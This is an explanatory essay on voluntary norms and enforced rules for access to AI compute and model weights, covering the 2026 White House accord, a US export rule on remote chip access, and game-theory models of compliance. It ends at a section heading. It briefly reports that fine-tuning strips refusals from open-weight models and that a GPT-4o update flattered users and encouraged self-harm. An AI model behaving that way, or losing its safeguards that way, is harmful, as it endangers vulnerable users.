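# Voluntary norms and enforced rules for access to AI computing power and AI models

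## Compute, model weights, and the difference between a norm and a rule

Access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on AI models and the computing power, or compute, that trains and runs them. Governments and companies try to control who can get access to both. Some of their controls are norms of responsible behaviour, which are stated expectations of how states or companies should act, with no legal duty to comply and no legal penalty for a breach. Others are enforced rules, which are legal requirements that an authority can apply through licences, fines, prosecution or loss of access.

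The United States produced an example of each in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Since an order of the same day, US government documents have used "super intelligence" to mean AI, not AI beyond human ability.) Under the accord, developers of the most capable models are to run internal controls, have a team and an outside auditor check those controls, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), so a company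 that ignores it risks embarrassment but not a fine.

The enforced rule is an export control, a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that already owns the chips also needs a licence before taking on such a customer.

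### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are industrial buildings with their own large power supply, cooling and fast networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Many AI developers don't own a data centre and instead rent time on someone else's chips over the internet, which export lawyers call remote access.

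Training turns compute and data into a model. A model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers. During training, chips run text, images or other data through the network, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the numbers to reduce that error. After an enormous number of repetitions, these numbers, called the model weights, contain what the model has learned. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

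Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen. Most AI compute, however, goes to running millions of copies for millions of users. Developers have kept buying more compute because it has reliably produced better models. The amount used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 into 2023.

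### Levels of access to a model

A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. The most closed option is to keep the model inside the company. A chat window lets the public type requests and read answers. A paid interface, usually called an API, lets customers' own software send the requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it a little further on their own data. In all these arrangements, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. In an open-weight release, by contrast, anyone may download the weights. Some developers also publish the training data and code.

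*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws a line on this spectrum at the release of the weights, because it treats everything past that point as irreversible. Two OpenAI releases show why. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. A few months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month from a single hosting site. If it had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it.

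Withdrawing the file from public sites keeps out casual users, who will not look for a copy elsewhere, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Determined users will still find a copy that somebody has stored or reposted.

Publishing a model's weights also ends most of the developer's ability to supervise its use. With a closed model, the company can run know-your-customer checks (finding out who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the purchase), watch for misuse and cut off offenders. With open weights, it generally cannot tell who is running the model or for what. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places this loss of oversight among the main misuse risks. Users can easily switch off filters shipped with the model. Refusals trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but fine-tuning can do it, and Casper and colleagues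 note that thousands of open-weight text models already have versions tuned to disable their safeguards.

People value open weights for these same features. Researchers with no tie to the developer can examine the model's inner workings, and anyone can build on it without a company's permission. These models are also not far behind the best closed models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks.

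### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good target for policy because it has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

Large amounts of computing power are detectable because a cluster big enough to train a frontier model needs a building the size of several football fields and a power connection that somebody has to approve. A copy of the model's weights, by contrast, fits on storage media that a person can carry.

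Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. A cloud company can close a customer's account, and as a last resort whoever has the chip can unplug it. Chips are rivalrous too, because nobody else can use the capacity that one user's job occupies. By contrast, copying weights takes nothing from the original holder and costs almost nothing, so each new holder can become a new source. The US government faced this problem with another kind of information in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

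An inspector can also count chips, and each type has a known speed and memory. The remote-access rule relies on this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence once a data centre provides a covered company with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity that can be added up across chips. There is no comparable unit for the capability of a set of weights.

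Finally, very few firms make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced production processes. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines made by one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. Those shares can change, but a regulator who wants to reach most of the world's advanced chips still needs to deal with only a handful of firms.

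The contrast is not absolute. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high on concentration. The model ratings seem right when the weights have never left the developer. Few companies can train such a model, and a company can guard its own servers, though a hacker or a disloyal employee may still take a copy. The company loses its remaining control when it publishes the weights.

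Controls on chips also have weaknesses. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite photographs of a known data centre do not show whether its chips are training a model, serving a chatbot or doing work unrelated to AI, so finding out requires records from the operator. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed compute threshold misses more models with that capability over time.

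Model weights can't be used without chips, and the largest open-weight models need substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes cheaper misuse, one of the risks it lists, as concentrated among well-resourced actors. A limit on compute can therefore still hinder someone who has already downloaded a model, though it may not hinder them much if a few dozen chips are enough.

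US export law currently focuses much more on chips than on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule that extended control over rented compute also deleted a control on model weights. The deletion was part of the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

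"Voluntary" and "enforced" are the ends of a range, and much of what governments sign lies between them. The political scientists and lawyers Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three dimensions for placing an instrument within that range in *The Concept of Legalization*. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the parties, so that an injured party can bring a claim and demand a remedy. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, which limits the parties' ability to interpret it to suit themselves. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an agency, to interpret and apply the commitment and settle disputes.

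Two older agreements help show the middle of the range. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was an East–West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe that its signatories deliberately made legally non-binding. The placement of these two agreements below follows Abbott and colleagues, and the placement of the two American instruments comes from applying the same tests to their terms.

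| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule (2026) | High: binding US regulation | High on the compute threshold, lower on which applications succeed | High: an agency decides each application |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | High, with a right to withdraw | High | Almost none |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | None in law | Moderate | Little |
| White House accord (2026) | None in law | Low: lists types of control, sets no standard for them | Low: outside auditors, with no common authority over them |

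Some of these entries need qualifying. The remote-access rule has a numerical threshold but never defines "remote access", as the law firm WilmerHale observes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and the Bureau will judge licence applications case by case. The Bureau is also a third party only in relation to the companies, since it is not neutral between the United States and China. The accord does involve outsiders, because each company is to work with an independent auditor, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Any party to the Test Ban Treaty may leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

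The treaty falls between a norm and an enforced rule. It is more than a norm of responsible behaviour because it legally binds its parties, but no authority can fine a state for testing a bomb. An enforced rule, in the sense used here, needs both high obligation and a body with the power to act on a breach.

A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, telling drivers who usually go 50 miles per hour to "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a limit of 55. Vague wording can also be strong when a capable body interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what that covers. States that distrust such a body tend to ask for detail instead. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions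 of each crime to limit the court's discretion. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the general point that high precision can be a sign of low delegation.

None of the three dimensions measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues left it out deliberately, because if the definition of law included compliance, nobody could ask whether law produces it. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, was a published federal regulation with detailed licence requirements, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, nobody ever enforced it.

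### Norms among states and norms among companies

Who made the promise also matters. When a state breaks a non-binding commitment, other states can protest, publicise the breach or retaliate politically, but they have no legal claim, and no legislature can overrule a state that interprets the text to suit itself. Companies, however, are subject to governments that can legislate. The White House accord raises the possibility of turning its four steps into law over time, although Trump promised on the day he signed it that his government would not limit the development of AI.

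States carried out nuclear tests themselves, so a state that promised to stop could do so directly. But private companies own most AI compute and train most of the leading models, so a state that makes a promise about either has to get its companies to go along. That may take a domestic rule even where the international promise is only a norm. A head of state signed the accord, but the duties in it fall on the companies.

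For both kinds of promise, behaviour that matches the text is weak evidence that the text caused it. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had previously committed to them. Compliance means behaviour that matches a norm or rule for whatever reason, so a signatory that has an outside auditor next year will count as complying. The accord's effect is only the behaviour that would not have happened without it. Licences raise the same difficulty, because a chip may never reach a forbidden customer simply because nobody tried to sell it to one. An assessment has to establish, separately for compute and for models, how much norms have changed behaviour without enforcement, how much enforced rules have changed it, and whether the difference comes from the penalties or from the thing being controlled.

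## When a norm is followed without enforcement

Compliance with an unenforced norm depends first on what people would gain by breaking it. In a coordination problem, each party gains by doing what the others do, so each has little reason to cheat. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) cites examples from the political scientist Arthur Stein, including product standards and the international conventions on radio and air traffic. A pilot who ignored the common procedures would endanger their own plane as well as others.

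In a temptation problem, each party gains by breaking a norm that the others keep. Stein included in this group the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and the International Coffee Agreement, a market-sharing arrangement. A coffee producer does best when it quietly sells more than its share while all the others limit their sales, which keeps the price up.

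AI norms can be of either kind. If several companies adopt one standard form for reporting accidents, a company gains little by inventing its own. If they promise not to release a new model until outside testers have finished testing it, a company that releases early may win customers from the others.

Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised treating every problem of cooperation as a temptation problem. Fearon objects to sorting problems into coordination and temptation at all, because most real negotiations contain both, one after the other. Two governments might both prefer a cap on training compute to no cap, yet disagree over whether it should be equal or in proportion to the chips each already owns. They have to settle that disagreement before either can be tempted to cheat.

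### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a temptation problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties, A and B, each choose whether to keep a norm or breach it, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B keeps the norm | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the norm | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one party breaches the norm while the other keeps it, the one that breaches gets T = 5 (T for temptation) and the other gets 0. Each party gets R = 3 if both keep the norm and P = 1 if both breach it. If the parties meet only once, A does better by breaching whatever B does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

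Repetition can change this, because a party that breaches the norm today may lose the other side's restraint tomorrow. Let d be the weight a party puts on the next period compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a benefit next period counts for nine tenths of the same benefit now. The weight reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) paired people with an AI player in an experiment where each round led to another with probability 0.8. A player who cared only about total winnings would therefore have d = 0.8.

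Suppose both parties follow the norm until one of them detects a breach, and then both breach it forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Let q be the probability that the other side detects a given breach before the next period.

A party that always keeps the norm gets R in every period. Its total, with each later period weighted down, is

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A party that breaches once gets T now. With probability q the other side notices, and both get P in every later period. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and mutual restraint carries on. The total is

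T + d × [qP + (1 − q)R] / (1 − d).

Restraint is worth keeping up if the first total is at least as large as the second. Taking the common terms away from both sides leaves

T − R ≤ q(R − P) × d / (1 − d).

On the left is the one-time gain from a breach. On the right is the expected cost, which is the loss of R − P in every later period, weighted down for delay and multiplied by the chance of detection. Solving for d gives

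d ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + q(R − P)).

With the payoffs in the table and certain detection, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. If the other side detects only one breach in four, the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. A larger temptation raises it further.

| Temptation payoff | Detection certain (q = 1) | One breach in four detected (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| T = 13 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

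If the parties discount the future only because their relationship might end, a weight of 0.5 means they expect to deal with each other for 2 periods on average. The other thresholds correspond to 5 periods (for 0.80), 6 (for 0.83) and 21 (for 0.95).

Temptation and detection affect whether the norm is followed only through the ratio (T − R)/q, where T − R is the gain from a breach and q is the probability of detecting it. Raising T from 5 to 13 therefore weakens the norm as much as cutting the probability of detection from 100% to 20%.

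Fearon's own version of the model measures detection by delay instead of probability. A breach is always detected, but the breacher enjoys the temptation payoff until then. The incentive to breach depends on the delay multiplied by the rate at which a state discounts the future, so a government that discounts twice as steeply must be caught twice as fast to be deterred equally. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that work on international institutions has relied heavily on the repeated prisoner's dilemma since the mid-1980s. In that work, an institution's main job is to tell its members who is complying.

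### Assumptions behind the formula

The threshold holds only if the two parties face the same payoffs every period and neither knows which period will be the last. If both knew, they would breach in the last period, because neither would have any future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they would also breach in the period before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier period.

The formula also assumes that the victim does not learn of the breach from its own losses. In the table, the victim's payoff drops from 3 to 0, and if it can tell why, detection is certain whatever inspectors do. The formula therefore suits cases where the harm is delayed or hard to trace, such as when a rival trains a model in secret.

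This calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose each period of honest restraint carries a 10% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has breached, and the arrangement then ends permanently. With T = 5 and q = 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.95. A milder punishment would make such mistakes less harmful, but it would also deter breaches less. *Playing Against the Machine* cites earlier work finding that people in these experiments tend to be more forgiving than the grim trigger.

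Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) proved in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* a limit that applies to any pattern of punishment. They defined detectability as how much a breach changes what observers see. In any stable arrangement, a player's gain from breaching can't exceed the square root of (detectability × the variance of the player's payoffs × d / (1 − d)), where d is the discount factor, which is higher for more patient players. Patience can partly make up for poor monitoring, but if detectability is small enough relative to impatience, no scheme of threats will sustain restraint.

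Retaliation is harder to target when a norm has more than two parties. If one of ten companies breaches the norm, the other nine could all abandon it, but they would also be punishing each other. To retaliate more selectively, they need to know which company breached it.

Even when the threshold holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. *Playing Against the Machine* notes that mutual breach is also an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma, since a party that expects the other to breach can do no better than to breach too. The formula shows when restraint can last, but the parties still need some reason to expect it of each other.

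Fearon adds that a long future makes an agreement easier to keep but can make it harder to reach, because the parties will live with the terms for a long time and so hold out for better ones. In his model, when the two sides don't settle at once, halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay before they agree.

### When one breach wins a lasting lead

The most important assumption for AI is that retaliation works. The formula assumes that after a detected breach, the breacher receives only P, the payoff from mutual breach. Suppose instead that a single breach wins a lead worth L in every later period, whatever the other side does. The breacher's total is then T + dL / (1 − d). If L is at least as large as R, breaching is the better choice at every value of d. With T = 5, R = 3, L = 4 and d = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and breach 41. In this case, a more patient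 party has more reason to breach, because it puts more weight on the lead. Detection helps only if it comes while the others can still catch up.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled this for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI, with the follower six months behind. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes, the more chips it has. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months by month 24. As that time shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to detect a breach in time, and eventually the monitoring costs more than one of them gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents the inputs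 as a scenario, not as estimates, so the dates are weak evidence of when a real agreement would fail. The mechanism is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that compute grows and that a lead matters.

In other models, agreement is possible in more cases because a race is dangerous for the winner too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) works through a case in which winning is worth at most 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A state would then need about three-to-one odds of winning before breaking the agreement looked rational. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives a similar threshold for the leading country, which prefers a mutual pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be great enough. That threshold rises with the winner's advantage and with the leader's chance of losing, so a leader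 with a narrow margin is harder to persuade.

A lead may also be temporary. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats a winner-take-all race as a serious danger, but acknowledges that several actors might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or that spying and independent discovery might spread it. If so, L falls back towards P and the ordinary formula becomes a better guide. None of the models can settle these factual disagreements, and governments may act on their fears about L long before anyone can measure it.

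*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants were matched in pairs to compete in an idealised AI race. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback if the participant won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, and expected people to play more safely when it was higher. They found no significant difference between 60% and 90%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

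Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often than those ahead, though this result was statistically weaker. The researchers ran both analyses after their planned tests found no clear effects, and the participants were individuals in a short game, not governments or companies with advisers. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for norms in a close race, since one visible breach may provoke others even when everyone faces a high risk.

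### What a fine adds

An enforced rule can deter a breach without any future relationship. If an authority detects a breach with probability q and imposes a fine F, a single breach doesn't pay when

qF ≥ T − R.

With T = 5 and certain detection, a fine of 2 is enough. If the authority catches only one breach in four, the fine has to be 8, or 40 if T = 13. The required fine is the gain divided by the chance of detection, the same ratio that governs the norm. So when nobody can monitor compliance, a rule has much the same problem as a norm. The authority can raise F to make up for a low q, but only up to what the offender can pay, and the higher fine works only if the offender believes the authority will collect it.

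Where the parties also deal with each other repeatedly, the two deterrents add up. With T = 5 and q = 0.25, a fine of 4 reduces the expected gain from a breach by 1 and lowers the threshold for d from 0.8 to about 0.67. Rules can also prevent a breach, as when an agency refuses a licence and the seller never ships the chips. The fine formula doesn't include this effect, which still depends on someone detecting sellers who ship without applying for a licence.

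Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation*, modeled a whole population facing a penalty of this kind, with the chance of detection included. Some players always breach. The others start by cooperating and then copy whatever their partner did last. In Kangas's numerical example with no penalty, the cooperators do better than the breachers once they make up more than a third of the population. A penalty that removes half of the temptation payoff lowers that share to a fifth, and a penalty that removes all of the payoff lowers the share to a seventh, so most of the reduction comes from the first half of the penalty. Below the critical share, cooperators do worse than breachers and tend to die out, so the same penalty can succeed in one population and fail in another that started with fewer cooperators.

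### Expectations and conditional preferences

So far each party has cared only about its own payoffs. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri instead bases her account of social norms on a preference for following a norm on condition that others do. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso write that this preference depends on a belief that others will follow the norm and a belief about what people think one ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, both beliefs are necessary, because people who prefer to conform but doubt that others will won't act on their own view of what is right.

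Suppose that breaching a norm which others keep lowers a party's payoff in the table by 3, through shame or lost self-respect. Breaching alone is then worth 2 instead of 5, so a party does better to comply if the other complies. If the other party breaches, there is no shame, and breaching is still the better choice. The temptation problem has become a coordination problem, in which everyone may comply or nobody may, depending on what they expect. The norm can work even if no one is watching, because the shame comes from the party's own knowledge of the breach.

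Bicchieri's theory may not apply to states and companies, because it is about people, and institutions don't feel ashamed. The people who run them may, and an engineer who thinks a promise matters can refuse to help break it. But a board can replace its executives, and an executive who believes a competitor is already cheating may sincerely conclude that the promise has lapsed. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people followed their opponent's example. That fits this account, but it fits retaliation or a wish to catch up equally well, so the experiment can't show which motive they had.

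### Punishing those who fail to punish

Except where shame is enough, somebody has to react to a breach, and reacting often harms whoever does it. A company that stops buying from a supplier over a broken promise loses the supplier, while other companies benefit from the improved behaviour without giving anything up, so each company would rather let another one act.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in 1986 with a computer simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of its twenty agents has a level of boldness, which governs how readily it breaches the norm, and a level of vengefulness, which governs how readily it punishes a breach it has seen. An agent that breaches gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that punishes a breach loses 2 points and takes 9 from the target. Successful agents leave more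 copies in the next generation. Over time vengefulness dies out, because punishers lose points that others keep, and then boldness takes over.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who see a violation and don't punish it. In all five of his simulation runs, each lasting 100 generations, the agents ended up following the original norm. Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed.

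This happens because, when agents are very cautious, the few remaining breaches are ones that hardly anyone can see. An agent who sees one and doesn't punish it is unlikely to be caught, so it avoids the cost of punishing. Vengefulness declines, which makes failing to punish even safer, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again. Galan and Izquierdo also found that the norm collapsed quickly when they cut the metanorm's costs and penalties to a tenth, which they considered more realistic because people rarely scold a colleague for failing to scold someone else. A larger temptation to break the norm preserved it in almost all runs, because more frequent breaches gave agents more chances to catch those who failed to punish.

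The simulation is far from any real negotiation, and its results change with details that have no clear counterpart among states. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that a community will police itself indefinitely once it has started. Axelrod says a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. By that definition, an accord that governments have signed but nobody reacts to is not yet a norm, though it is one in the sense of a stated expectation of responsible behaviour.

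### How a norm spreads among states

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposes that international norms pass through a life cycle. In the first stage, committed campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt the norm. These governments mostly agree for domestic reasons. If enough of them do, the norm reaches a tipping point and begins to cascade. Other governments then join because of pressure from abroad and concern for their standing, even without domestic demand. In the last stage, the norm becomes so familiar that officials no longer think of breaking it.

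Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. They also argued that some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A ban on landmines gains little from the support of a country that neither makes nor uses them. Similarly, support for a norm on frontier AI from a hundred countries with hardly any advanced chips would matter less than support from the two or three countries that have most of them.

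adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on the article, objects that the argument can go in a circle. If the evidence that people approved of slavery is that slavery existed, their approval can't also explain why it existed. To avoid this, a researcher needs evidence of the norm other than the behaviour, such as excuses that governments offer for a breach or records of officials rejecting an option as unacceptable. The tipping point has a similar weakness, because it is much easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

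### Clarity, capacity and locally made rules

Parties sometimes break a norm without meaning to. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On compliance* that states generally intend to keep their international agreements, and that failures often come from vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or circumstances that change faster than policy can. For example, a government may promise that no company on its territory will sell compute for a forbidden purpose, but have no office that can check. Clarifying the text and helping the government build that office would do more good than threatening it.

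Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can test the general claim that states mostly comply, or the opposite claim that they cheat whenever it suits them. In Fearon's model, governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate it seriously, so the agreements that exist are disproportionately ones that were easy to keep. A high compliance rate may therefore be a poor guide to whether states would keep a harder promise, and it can't by itself show that the agreement had an effect.

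In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the economist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that share a resource such as a fishery or an irrigation system. Users had much to gain from breaking their own rules and taking too much, but they often kept the rules anyway. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, she identified features that robust arrangements tend to have and failed ones usually lack. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* defines several of them. The limits of the resource and the list of rightful users are clear. What each user may take depends on local conditions and on what the user contributes. Most people affected by the rules can help change them, and monitors check both the resource and its users.

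The communities Ostrom studied handled enforcement themselves. Users watched each other and punished offenders, usually mildly at first, without waiting for a court. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports that many communities had managed shared resources well over long periods, but others had failed to stop overuse.

How far Elinor Ostrom's findings on shared resources apply to AI is uncertain. Villagers who share an irrigation canal can see who opened a gate, and they expect to be neighbours for years. AI companies can't easily see what their rivals are doing, and a lead gained this year may put some of them out of business. Users of a shared resource also need some freedom to make and apply their own rules, but rival companies that jointly agreed to cut off a rule-breaker could face a claim under the Sherman Act. The closest fit may be the small group of firms that make and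 rent out advanced chips, since they deal with the same customers repeatedly and can refuse service.

### Six conditions for compliance without enforcement

These theories start from different motives but often point to the same conditions. Six of these conditions can be used to judge a particular norm. A norm doesn't have to meet all six, because a strong condition can partly make up for a weak one, as when there is little temptation to break the norm but breaches are hard to detect. However, if a breach would win a lasting lead, the norm can fail even when the other conditions are favorable.

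1. A party gains little by breaching. Norms do best where the forbidden act has few uses or cheap substitutes. They do worst where one breach could decide a race.

2. Others can see a breach and tell who committed it. They also have to find out while a response would still make a difference, and without raising many false alarms.

3. The norm draws a precise line. Parties then know what they have promised, and a breacher has less room to call its conduct compliant.

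4. Only a few actors are capable of the forbidden act, they have all joined, and they expect to keep dealing with each other. A single capable outsider can undo the restraint of everyone else, however many signatures the text has.

5. Each party expects the others to comply. Conditional preferences depend on this, and so does the repeated game, in which mutual breach is always a possible outcome too.

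6. A breach has a cost that doesn't depend on a court. It may be retaliation in kind, lost business, the resignation of key staff or damage to something the breacher itself uses. Somebody must be willing to impose any cost that doesn't arise by itself, even when doing so is expensive.

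## How researchers tell whether a norm or a rule changed behaviour

Governments and companies tend to promise what they already planned to do, so they may comply with a norm that has had no effect on them. Researchers call this the selection problem.

Suppose ten companies sign a pledge to hire an outside auditor and ten others don't. A year later, nine of the signatories have an auditor and so do three of the others. Compliance is 90%, and the gap between the two groups is 60 percentage points. But if eight of the signatories would have hired an auditor anyway, the pledge changed the behaviour of one company. In general,

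gap between signatories and others = effect of the pledge + gap that would have existed anyway.

In this example the effect is 10 points and selection accounts for the other 50. A researcher can observe only the total.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares measuring a treaty's effect to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy decline, so comparing the two groups' health afterwards shows little about the drug. Medical researchers solve this by assigning patients at random. Political scientists can't assign treaties that way, so they have to compare signatories with similar countries that did not sign, or model the decision to sign.

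### Easy promises and deep ones

Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer wording and practical help to threats, and wanted more openness about who was doing what. They distrusted sanctions because only the major powers can impose them alone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states keep most treaties but argued that enforcement still matters.

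Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The two districts' orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Counting treaty violations has the same flaw if governments sign only the treaties they will find easy to keep.

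Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. If each period counts for 0.95 of the one before, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut. Even a threat to abandon it forever, the grim trigger, supports a cut of only about 37%. Countries that can't make strong threats would therefore sign shallow treaties and have an excellent compliance record.

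Treaties with little enforcement often seem to require little that countries would not have done anyway. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction. The second left room for a 50–70% increase in nuclear weapons. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it.

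In trade, enforcement became stronger as governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either side in a dispute could veto the ruling. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have agreed to the deeper cuts without stronger enforcement. This is plausible, but governments that wanted freer trade may also have been more willing to accept stronger enforcement, so both could have increased without either causing the other.

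Some arms treaties fit the argument badly. The START agreement cut the warheads it covered by 40% and made no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaty. They may be right, but their reply shows a weakness in their test. A treaty's depth depends on an estimate of what states would have done without it, so a critic can call almost any inconvenient treaty shallow by changing that estimate.

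Researchers can more easily tell whether a rule changed behaviour when the rule changes but the parties stay much the same. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged at least three times the legal limit. Governments then began to require tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but nearly all owners installed them. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day.

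Supporters of Chayes and Chayes's view credit openness for the change in the tankers' behaviour, while Downs and colleagues emphasise the detentions. Researchers can't tell from this case which mattered more, because the new rule made breaches both easier to see and more expensive. The case is still better evidence of a rule's effect than a compliance rate, because the same industry had ignored the earlier limits for more than twenty years.

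### A currency promise to the International Monetary Fund

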